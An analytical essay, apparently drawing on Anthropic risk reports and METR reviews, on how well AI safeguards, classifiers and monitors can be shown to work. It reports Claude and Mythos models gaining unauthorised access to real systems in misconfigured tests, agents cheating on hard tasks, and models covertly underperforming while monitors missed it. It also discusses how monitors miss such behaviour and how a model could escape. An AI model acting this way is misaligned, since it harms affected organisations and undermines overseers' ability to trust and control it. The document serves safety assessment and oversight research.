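Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges there while the classifiers were off, according to The Next Web's account of the August 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic disclosed the gap. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these workers, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat model.

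The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing from these platforms reached a reviewer. For eleven months, Anthropic's staff could not have told from the empty log alone whether nobody had asked for anything dangerous or nobody was checking.

In February, while the gap was open, Anthropic wrote that if its output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful requests, it would treat that period as similar to one with a public universal jailbreak, "although worse". It expected such events to be rare. By that standard, contractors on these platforms had the equivalent of a jailbreak every day for eleven months, compared with the forecast of one day in five to ten. The forecast was still accurate for ordinary customers, but an average over all users would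 have hidden the difference between the two groups.

### Why the earlier checks did not reveal it

Anthropic was already comparing what its classifiers blocked on its own service and on the Amazon and Google clouds, to test whether they were running. This is a form of re-performance, and a good way to discover that the classifiers have stopped working on one of the three. But the test did not cover the human feedback platforms, where the classifiers were off for eleven months. It could have passed every day of that period, however many prompts it used, without detecting the failure.

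Anthropic also took a periodic inventory of its models across the products and services through which people reach them, to confirm that its safeguards still applied. An inventory can fail in the same way as the test if it starts from a list of customer products. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has since acknowledged that its February report did not consider the human feedback platforms "as a risk surface".

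A completeness check avoids this problem because it starts from the model instead of from a list. Every answer uses computing power, so it can be counted no matter who asked the question. If Anthropic had compared the number of answers its models produced with the number its classifiers examined, the totals would have differed by up to 133 million, apart from known exemptions, and someone would have had to explain the difference. The two counts need to come from separate systems, because a setting that turned off both would hide the gap again.

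### What the search of the transcripts found

Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could search them afterwards. It used a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, to read everything that people had typed on the platforms during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. The figures from The Next Web break down as follows:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
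| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | None mentioned |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

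The 62 transcripts deserved the closest reading if the red-teaming label was reliable. But Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a role would have been ideal cover, because red-teamers were employed to ask a model for dangerous biological information. Staff read 30 transcripts from the red-teaming group. If they drew these from the 378 flagged ones and found none concerning, up to about 34 of the 378 could still have been concerning, at 95% confidence under simple sampling theory. A small team could have read all 378 in a few days.

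The more important uncertainty is how many harmful transcripts Sonnet 5 missed. None of the accounts by The Next Web, ai.rud.is and Mowshowitz gives a miss rate, and without one, we can't tell from the number of flagged transcripts how many harmful ones there were in total. Sonnet 5 also judged what people typed, so it could have missed someone who asked a series of innocent-sounding questions and received answers that were dangerous in combination.

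A practical way to measure the flagging model's miss rate is to give it transcripts already known to be harmful and count how many it catches. If it caught 100 out of 100, its miss rate on similar material would probably be below 3%. Reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations would hardly help. If 100 of the 133 million exchanges were harmful, a reviewer would have to read about four million to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

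Anthropic may already have the data to test how often Sonnet 5 misses harmful biology requests. Its red-teamers wrote harmful requests on purpose, and the company presumably knows which exercises concerned biology. The published count of 378 flagged transcripts would mean a miss rate of 5.5% if there were 400 such transcripts in total, or about 81% if there were 2,000. Red-teamers may also ask more openly than a careful attacker would, which would make the measured miss rate too low.

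Miss rates can be high even in carefully designed systems. Mowshowitz describes a filter in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use that cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discarded most of the true detections. That system detects other kinds of behaviour, so its figures don't carry over to Sonnet 5, but they are a reason to measure the miss rate.

A high miss rate would matter less if an attacker needed many conversations. If Sonnet 5 had an 80% chance of missing each harmful conversation, independently of the others, the chance that it missed all thirty of one attacker's conversations would be about 0.1%. The search was therefore better suited to catching a novice who needs dozens of answers than an expert with a single question. But independence is a generous assumption, because an attacker who disguised every request in the same way might have got all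 thirty past the flagging model.

The argument from short conversations is weaker, because a person can ask for help over many short conversations instead of one long one. The average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges over the eleven months, or eight a day, far more than the dozens a novice would need.

Few people want a biological weapon, which is a better reason to think that nobody misused the gap. Righetti estimates that about 0.03 per million science graduates try to make a virus each year. If the same rate held for the 50,000 contractors, the chance that they included even one such person was about one in 700. An attacker might have sought out the job, but would first have had to know about a gap that Anthropic had not noticed. Anthropic was probably right that little harm resulted. Since the classifiers prevented nothing on these platforms, this was mostly because attackers are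 rare.

### The revised rating and the stolen key

In February, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. It has since raised its rating for that period to low, because its classifiers had covered less of the traffic than it believed at the time. It did not find that the models were more capable, or the classifiers easier to defeat, than it had thought.

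Anthropic added that the discovery made it more likely that there were other, similar problems it didn't know about. That inference is right, and it applies to the present as well as the past, because a developer who finds one unlisted surface has learned that its lists are incomplete. Mowshowitz says that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route without any classifiers rather than a jailbreak.

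Outsiders have little evidence here beyond the company's own account. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a different part of the August document for METR, using only the internal version of the text (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a second incident on the same platforms. Some of the vendors' workers had found a flaw that gave them an API key, which they used to access models they had not been assigned. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which was available this way without biological classifiers for about two weeks. The Next Web reports that nobody took model weights or accessed customer data. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

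The 90-minute response was impressive, but it accounts for less than half a percent of the two weeks. The uplift model counts the time to notice a failure and the time to correct it equally, and here nearly all of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew. A developer that practises only its response to alarms will not shorten the time it takes to notice a failure. The gap in the classifiers lasted eleven months. In the 2025 simulation by Clymer and colleagues, safeguards could be down for three months before the risk crossed the threshold, but that simulation assumed that every attacker would learn of the failure at once, which did not happen here.

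### Test environments with an open connection

During the same summer, Anthropic discovered that another safeguard had not been working. Developers test a model's hacking skills in isolated computer networks with its usual refusals and classifiers off, so the isolation has to prevent harm on its own. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a third-party test environment had an incorrect setting that left it connected to the internet. In three incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

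The earliest incident took place in April 2026, and nobody detected it for about three months. US Representative Casar (2026) gave this timeline in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, drawing on the company's reply to his earlier questions. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar saw nothing in the reply to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

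The review covered 141,006 runs. Casar asked what period and which kinds of test these came from, and whether Anthropic could now say there were no other incidents. Mowshowitz treats all 141,006 as runs in which the model had open internet access, whereas Casar calls them the runs Anthropic reviewed. If only a few thousand runs had internet access, three incidents would be a much higher rate for connected models.

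In both failures, Anthropic was wrong about a setting it relied on, and nobody found the consequences until someone reread old transcripts. Both also involved outside companies, whose systems a developer can more easily overlook. The harm differed, since the models in the test environments reached real systems, while Anthropic found no clear misuse by its contractors.

A simple test of operation would probably have revealed the open connection. Before each run, an ordinary program inside the environment could try to contact an outside address, and the run would go ahead only if the attempt failed. Network logs are another source of evidence, and Casar asked whether anyone had collected them for these environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. By his account, a team at OpenAI had noticed unauthorised communication by its models in late May, but nobody escalated it.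 Auditors guard against this by sampling past warnings and finding out what happened after each one.

Anthropic told Casar that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented what the models did. This claim is about how the safeguards are designed to work, and Casar objected that outsiders could not test it without the logs. It also holds only if those safeguards are running, an assumption that had just failed on the human feedback platforms. In a later update on the incidents, Anthropic said it had introduced more thorough monitoring, hardened its environments, and set requirements for partners who run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

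UK AISI reported another incident in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so no isolation had failed. The incident is evidence of how the model behaved, not of whether a safeguard was running.

### Misuse that Anthropic caught

Developers also publish cases of misuse they stopped. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. These cases show that people do try to misuse the models and that at least some of the company's detection works.

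The biological case that received the most attention was a request for help with a grant application. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reported that the proposed research aimed to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and that Anthropic's systems blocked the request. The safeguard was therefore running on that traffic and detected a dangerous subject. Blocking the request may have been right, but it provides little evidence about how the classifiers would perform against the secretive novice in Anthropic's main threat model, who has little in common with a person applying for scientific funding.

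In many of the hacking cases, Anthropic disrupted the attackers only after they had done damage. Criminals using Claude stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, and in another breach they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Anthropic's term "disrupted" therefore covers both requests that never got an answer and accounts that it closed after a successful attack. A threat report would be much better evidence about safeguards if it reported the two separately and gave the time from first misuse to detection in each case.

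Attackers stole AI API keys belonging to one of their targets and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If such a key had belonged to a life sciences customer exempt from the biological classifiers, a patient attacker might have had time to collect dozens of answers. Anthropic says it monitors exempt accounts and searches specifically for their leaked keys, so it might have noticed sooner.

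Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse involved Claude Fable or the Mythos models, and Anthropic points to their stronger cybersecurity safeguards. Those safeguards may be the reason, but Fable was available for only part of the period and access to Mythos was restricted, so attackers had fewer opportunities to misuse these models. Some people may also have misused them without being caught. Separating these explanations would require knowing how many cases to expect from models with that much use and ordinary safeguards.

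The threat report also can't show what share of misuse Anthropic catches, because it describes only selected cases and the company doesn't know about the ones it missed. Ecologists have the same problem when they count animals, and they estimate the total by comparing two independent counts. Suppose a developer detects 40 operations in a year, and outside investigators working from victims' computers detect 10, including 4 that the developer also detected. The developer caught 40% of the operations the investigators found. If it caught the same share of all operations, there were about 100. The true total is higher if both tend to find the same careless attackers.

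Investigators already collect some of the evidence for such a comparison. In July 2026, Microsoft reported on a method of theft used by a suspected Russian espionage group that also appears among Anthropic's cases. One match is far too few for an estimate, but developers and security companies could compare their complete lists in confidence and publish only the totals.

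## When the risk is the model's own behaviour

In a misuse case, a safeguard stops a model from helping a malicious person it would otherwise help. No malicious person was involved in the misconfigured test environments, where Claude models broke into real systems while working on exercises that testers had set. To control this kind of risk, a developer has to restrain the model itself, and good evidence about the safeguards is harder to get.

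A model may recognise that it is being tested. A misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developer would reject, would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test, so its good behaviour there would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Participants in a jailbreak bounty also know they are in a test, but they earn money by breaking the safeguard, so their failure to break it is evidence that the safeguard works.

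Serious misbehaviour seems to be rare, which makes a monitor's flags laborious to review and its catch rate hard to measure. Suppose one session in 100,000 involves real sabotage, and a monitor catches 80% of those sessions but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million sessions, it would flag eight real cases and about 10,000 harmless ones. Developers wouldn't know about the two real cases it missed, and ten cases are far too few to measure a catch rate anyway, so developers stage artificial ones.

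Developers use the same models to build and run their safeguards, so a misaligned model might help write a classifier, which an outside attacker doesn't get to do. Anthropic uses Claude heavily for its own coding. It also had Claude Opus 4.5 score each of its training tasks from 0 to 100 to check whether they encouraged models to seek power. No task scored above 18, although the scoring failed to run on about 4% of them and people checked those instead.

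### From Opus 4 to Opus 4.6

Anthropic has addressed this danger in a series of sabotage risk reports. It uses "sabotage" to mean a model with access to an organisation's systems tampering with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for requirements the company's policy might later impose. The balance between absence claims and safeguard claims in the reports has changed since then.

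| | Summer 2025: Opus 4 | February 2026: Opus 4.6 | August 2026: Mythos 5 and Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous goals | Unlikely to have any that are stable across conversations | Very unlikely to have any it pursues consistently | Severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely |
| Covert ability | Unreliable on long tasks; can't reliably cover its tracks on complex ones | Very unlikely to be able to hide such goals; limited hidden reasoning and long-term planning | Unlikely to have strong covert abilities |
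| Safeguards | Monitoring and security, "incomplete but nontrivial" | Monitoring and security manage the remaining risk | Likely, or in the worst case somewhat likely, to prevent catastrophic harm |
| Rating | Very low but not negligible | Very low but not negligible | Low |

In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) made three general claims, all about what Opus 4 could not or would not do. It cited safeguards only when assessing nine specific pathways to harm, such as planting flaws in code or copying the model's weights to an outside computer. It considered its evidence strong against pathways that require long, reliable and hidden work, and weaker against one-off actions. It also warned that near-future models might be able to subvert many of the tests and safeguards it was using.

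Within months, the claims of limited ability had weakened. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at tasks that take a human specialist hours. Opus 4.6 was also much better than its predecessors at completing a suspicious side task unnoticed when testers told it to.

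Anthropic therefore put more weight on the claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals. It argued that similar models had been in wide use without warning signs, that its tests had found no such goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. Its researchers had also tried to create misaligned models on purpose, and found that small changes to the ordinary training process did not readily produce one that was consistently or subtly misaligned.

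The safeguards had to address the remaining risk, mainly that the model pursues a dangerous goal only in particular situations. Anthropic admitted that its case against this was weaker because it depended on which situations the testers had tried. It also used claims of absence to argue that the safeguards would work. A model is easier to monitor if it can't carry out complex long-term plans or reason much without writing its reasoning down, and it is unlikely to be resisting the monitoring if it has no consistent dangerous goals.

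This is a weaker position than the one in biology, where the classifiers are useful however much the model knows. If Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals and could hide them, Anthropic's main argument would fail, and it would also have less reason to trust the safeguards.

### What METR accepted and what it doubted

Anthropic asked METR to review both assessments. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided an unredacted text, an internal review, sample data from its alignment tests and the evidence it had used to rule out a higher capability threshold. METR also questioned staff, including about how they had checked their monitors' accuracy. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine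 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report.

Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR's main objection was that this didn't rule out simpler misaligned reasoning, so Anthropic might be too confident in its monitoring. They also disagreed about whether a model would have a reason to pretend to be less able than it is. Anthropic argued that an unreliable model gets less access, so pretending would usually work against the model's own goals. METR replied that a model might do it to mislead researchers about the trend in capabilities and wait for a better opportunity.

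For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again shared the full text, including five passages it had withheld from the public, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR reviewed versions from February and March and agreed both times that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR was less satisfied with Anthropic's reasoning. It agreed that the tests had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but it was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden them.

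That uncertainty matters because, as with the searches of black markets, the clean test result is reassuring only if the tests would probably have exposed a real problem. To estimate that probability, Anthropic needs separate evidence, such as whether its testers can find goals that colleagues have deliberately trained into a model.

METR faulted the tests mainly because they relied on artificial scenarios, without an in-depth analysis of how often Opus 4.6 recognised that the scenarios were artificial and whether this changed its behaviour. METR also knew of mild misbehaviour that the tests had not caught, and suspected there was more. Anthropic had never stated how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a standard, people can dismiss each new example as too minor to matter.

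The argument from earlier models didn't fully persuade METR either. Anthropic was reassured by Opus 4.5's good record because it considered Opus 4.6 similar enough. After learning privately how the training had changed, METR thought the differences were too large for strong reassurance, and wanted experiments showing that changes of that size leave a model's behaviour intact. Its other major objection was that little of the evidence put an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. For that limit, Anthropic relied mainly on a small staff survey, as it had in its argument about automated research.

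An error in one experiment can reduce confidence in others, even when it makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic told METR privately that its side-task experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at hiding side tasks than the published scores implied. METR became slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

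METR added in its summary of the review that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### The August formula

By August 2026, Anthropic had made the structure of its argument more explicit. Mowshowitz explains that it divides the risk into separate types of misalignment and breaks each one into three factors:

> risk = likelihood of misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × fraction not prevented

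The types differ in whether people already know about the misalignment and how widely it appears. Pervasive misalignment affects behaviour across a broad range of inputs, so testers should have a good chance of seeing it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough that they might miss it. Anthropic makes these claims about the factors:

| Type of misalignment | Likelihood | Expected harm | Catastrophic harm prevented? |
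|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since people have observed it | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No separate claim | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Anthropic combines this with the next factor | Low, counting how likely it is | Likely |

The first two factors cover claims that the behaviour is absent, and the last covers claims about safeguards. Anthropic can't argue that known misalignment, such as cheating on tasks, is absent, so it has to argue that the harm is small and that safeguards would stop most of it. For pervasive misalignment, the argument depends almost entirely on such misalignment being very unlikely. Safeguards add much less to that argument, because the claim is only that they are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

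All the factors in the formula depend on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, so an error in that claim could make them all wrong. Suppose the company puts the likelihood of pervasive misalignment at 1% and the fraction not prevented at 30%. The product is 0.3% of the possible harm. If it then learns that the model can act covertly, it might raise the likelihood to 5% because its clean tests are less reassuring, and the fraction not prevented to 90% because its monitors are less reassuring too. The product is now 4.5%, fifteen times higher.

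Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the first were false. Mowshowitz also rejects the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. He argues that if such misalignment exists, people have already failed to detect it, and they are unlikely to have prevented harm from something they didn't notice. This seems right for safeguards that depend on detection, but it is less convincing for barriers such as network isolation, which can limit what a model does even if nobody suspects it is misaligned.

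For harms that people can still reverse, Anthropic argues that a model would probably have to try many times, and that monitors would catch at least one attempt. As with the search of the contractors' transcripts, this depends on the attempts being independent, because whatever hides the first may hide the rest. Mowshowitz doubts the argument because developers already detect and tolerate a good deal of minor misbehaviour, so a serious attempt might not stand out.

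The argument doesn't work for irreversible harms. If a model has already copied its weights to a computer the developer doesn't control, catching its next attempt is too late. Anthropic assesses these harms separately and argues that its safeguards would probably prevent them too. Mowshowitz is unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from escaping, and he sees no reason to assume the consequences would be mild if Model 2 escaped.

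### Why the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

Axios reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk because of recent cybersecurity incidents. In the September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". It had not concluded that its models had dangerous goals. According to Mowshowitz, the company thought its main claims supported a rating of "very low" for the pathways they covered but chose "low" out of caution.

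Mowshowitz points out that the total risk could not have been "very low" anyway, because it can't be lower than any of its parts. Anthropic rated one part, the risk from someone deliberately making a model misaligned, as low.

The incidents were a good reason to be less certain, because they concerned both the models' behaviour and Anthropic's ability to notice it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth incident to the three the company had already disclosed. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed another set from tests with internet access, which staff came across in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

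The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. This was before Anthropic finished its sabotage assessment of that model, and before METR was partly reassured by the lack of major incidents in public use. The incident doesn't contradict METR, because it occurred in a test where Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. But it went undiscovered for about seven months. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to Anthropic's argument that it would notice if its models were behaving very badly, pointing out that Anthropic had not noticed its tests were connected to the internet.

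Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training tasks and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four known cases is encouraging, but a search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Claude was also reviewing other Claude models, so the result depends partly on trusting the kind of system under investigation.

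Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in the separate incident at UK AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organisations. The institute had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that protect public models, so the result doesn't show how often such actions would get past those safeguards. But it does make it hard to treat misbehaviour as unlikely in that setting.

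Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the dispute as being over whether the improvement comes from better training or from models realising that they are being tested. Better training would strengthen the claim that the risk is absent, but if the models recognised the test, the results provide little evidence about how they would behave in real use.

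Test awareness has become more common. In November, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compared Anthropic's figures for how often a model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. This happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The blogger's main complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A model that suspects a test may behave better, but one that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid on a real network. Leaving the 43% out of the analysis would not solve the problem, because the scenarios that models recognise may be the most tempting.

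### AI agents inside four companies

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR had access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main conclusion, which is that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people knowing.

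During the same period, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. The two findings are compatible, because starting a small rogue deployment falls far short of causing a catastrophe. But a developer who accepts the earlier finding can no longer argue that its agents are unable or unwilling to start one. It has to show that the agents couldn't keep the deployment going or do much with it, or that safeguards would find it in time. Anthropic was in a similar position with Opus 4 and biological weapons, where failing to rule out an ability was enough to make safeguards necessary.

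The evidence on the safeguards is more limited. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an unofficial summary of METR's findings, says that monitors caught over 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios, so they might miss nearly one staged case in five. That could be good enough against a plan that requires many visible steps, but it would be a poor defence against a single irreversible action. It is unknown whether real misbehaviour would be easier or harder to catch than staged misbehaviour.

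The summary also counts 44 documented incidents of misalignment. We can't turn that number into a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents performed and how thoroughly anyone looked for incidents. The more useful figure is the 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks that involved cheating. Cheating is mostly a nuisance, but it means the formula's first factor is far from small for known misalignment. It also complicates the claims about the agents' ability, because some of those successes may not reflect real skill.

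Models probably also have more opportunity for sabotage now, because companies are handing them more research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. With more automation, people check a smaller share of the work themselves and rely more on monitors.

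### When an old detection rate no longer applies

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. A detection rate measured on one generation of models is therefore probably too high for the next. An old result for a classifier that screens users can stay valid as long as the attackers and the classifier stay the same. But when a monitor checks the model's own behaviour, every release changes what it has to detect, so developers need to test the monitor again each time.

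In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its monitors had mostly missed a model doing worse work without saying so. This points to another limit of an earlier detection rate, which covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers included in the test. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of attempts to gain unauthorised access but only 20% of cases of deliberate underperformance. If the two are equally common, it catches 50% overall, but a developer who tested only for unauthorised access would report 80%.

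Underperformance on safety research is also one of the pathways to catastrophe that Anthropic considers, and the company argues that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from it. Mowshowitz agrees that people would probably catch a model that was consciously holding back, at least over time. He is less confident that they would catch a model that does worse because it lacks motivation, which he thinks already happens to some extent. OpenAI's result supports his doubt, although it comes from OpenAI's model and monitors rather than Anthropic's.

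### Several imperfect layers

Since no single measure is good enough, developers combine them. Anthropic reviews logs of its models' work after the fact, runs security monitoring, and checks proposed code changes before accepting them. It also isolates some models from other systems, blocks certain actions, and protects the weights against theft. If each layer catches most of what the others miss, mediocre safeguards could be very effective together. Developers can also improve one layer at a time without waiting for a perfect monitor.

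A second layer of safeguards helps less when it misses the same dangerous actions as the first. If each layer misses 10% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both (0.1 × 0.1). The second layer adds nothing if both miss exactly the same actions, because 10% still get through.

The real miss rate will usually be somewhere in between. Suppose one dangerous action in ten is hard to recognise, and each layer misses 70% of these hard cases and about 3.3% of the easy ones, so that it still misses 10% overall. Even if the two layers' misses are independent within each group, both layers miss nearly half of the hard cases (0.7 × 0.7), which is about 5% of all dangerous actions.

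| How the misses are related | One layer misses | Two layers miss | Three layers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Some cases hard for every layer | 10% | 5% | 3.4% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If a developer reports only that each layer misses 10%, any of these rows could apply. With three layers, the fraction not prevented in Anthropic's formula could differ by a factor of 100.

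Misses are likely to overlap for several reasons. If every monitor uses a version of Claude, all of them may share its blind spots. One wrong setting can also turn off several layers at once, as happened to the classifiers and their log on the human feedback platforms. Layers can also share a threat model, in which case all of them may miss a pathway it leaves out. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic prepared its defences with eight specific pathways in mind and then assessed its safety against those same eight.

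When several layers share an assumption, the chance that it is false also limits how reliable they can be together. Suppose all the detection layers would fail if a model had strong covert abilities, and there is a 5% chance that it does. Adding more layers that rely on the same assumption can't bring the chance of total failure below 5%.

Adding layers that work differently is a better way to reduce the overlap. Isolation and limits on access can contain a harmful action whether or not anyone recognises the motive behind it. They also protect against honest mistakes, which Anthropic included in its February threat model but, by Mowshowitz's account, left out of the August one. Even these barriers aren't fully independent if the model being contained also writes their code, so people or unrelated systems should check that code.

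Developers can measure some of the overlap by running all the layers on the same cases and counting how many get past every one. With two layers that each miss 10% of cases, about three of 300 staged cases would get past both if the misses were independent, and about 15 would in the intermediate example above. A fairly small test could therefore distinguish the two, provided that the staged cases are hard in the same ways as real ones. Testing a single part of the system isn't enough. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview in April and corrected it three days later to make clear that its red team had tested one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole.

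## Safety cases: joining the evidence into one argument

Anthropic had to correct its account of the Mythos Preview tests because a test of one component supports a narrower claim than a test of the whole monitoring system. Readers can easily miss such differences in a long report. In a safety case, the developer states each claim separately and lists the evidence under it, so readers can check whether the evidence supports the claim.

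The developer starts with the conclusion, for example that a model with safeguards doesn't raise the risk of a biological attack above some limit. The developer then asks what must be true for the conclusion to hold, and repeats the question for each answer until reaching claims that a test, a record or an expert can support directly. The result is a tree with the conclusion at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

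### Two notations

Engineers commonly draw these trees in one of two ways. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the 1990s, each claim is a goal and goes in a rectangle. A parallelogram holds the strategy for splitting a goal into smaller ones, such as "consider each way of reaching the model", and a circle holds the evidence. GSN also has symbols for context and assumptions, which the developer can use to state that the case covers only novices using the public product.

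Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the British consultancy Adelard, has fewer symbols. The writer puts an argument between a claim and its support, explaining why the support is good enough. Suppose the claim is that novices can't get past a classifier, and the evidence is a bounty in which nobody did. The argument would be that the participants were at least as skilled as the novices and tried at least as hard, which is the step a sceptical reader would question.

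Clymer and colleagues set out their misuse case as an indented list of claims and evidence, without separate arguments. This makes the list shorter, but where the only evidence is "expert assessment", readers have to work out why that should be enough.

### The claims and their support

The top claim is that an AI assistant doesn't increase risk above a threshold. It depends on three others: that only one route to harm matters, that the risk from this route stays low if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, and that the safeguards do stay in place. Most of the detail supports the second claim.

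| Claim | Evidence offered | Type of support |
|---|---|---|
| No other route to harm matters | Experts' reading of capability tests | Expert judgement about an absence claim |
| The test requests represent what attackers would ask | Expert assessment | Expert judgement alone |
| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use | The only difference is one that experts consider harmless | Test design and expert judgement |
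| Red-teamers are more competent than novices | How the developer hires, pays and equips them | Test design |
| The model behaves the same in tests and in use | Reasons why hidden misbehaviour is implausible | Absence claims |
| The estimate of how much account bans slow attackers is not too high | A separate red team, adjusted for illegal methods | Test results and expert judgement |
| The uplift model doesn't understate the risk, now or after a sudden failure | Expert assessment | Expert judgement alone |
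| The developer corrects problems within a month | Its own policy | A promise |
| The safeguards stay in place | Its own policy, and no outsider seems motivated and able to remove them | A promise and an absence claim |

The developer in this case is hypothetical, so some of the evidence is only a placeholder. But the table still shows how much of a safeguard argument can depend on things red teams don't measure.

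### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, or to doubt that the evidence supports it. A working jailbreak would show that a claim of robustness is false. If the red team turned out to own shares in the developer, the claim might still be true, but the team's failure to find a jailbreak would be weaker evidence for it.

The claim that no other route matters is most likely to fail because of a threat nobody thought to test. It also has to cover people who aren't novices. Clymer and colleagues model only novices in detail, so their case depends on the assistant giving trained scientists no significant help. Anthropic could not have confidently claimed this for Claude Sonnet 5, because it was unsure how much that model might speed up experts.

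Anthropic's August report makes a similar claim about misalignment, that "threat modeling is sufficient". Mowshowitz rejects it because the company assessed itself against threats it had already prepared for. A developer could reduce this problem by asking a second group of experts to list threats without seeing the original list. If several of the most serious threats they identified were missing from the original, the claim would need more support.

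The paper's evidence about the red team is unusually specific. The developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them large sums for success, gives them no equity, and drops those who do much worse than the others. It trains on their attempts only when it patches a jailbreak. Anthropic trains on what its bounty participants try, so it couldn't offer this last piece of evidence without also using new testers.

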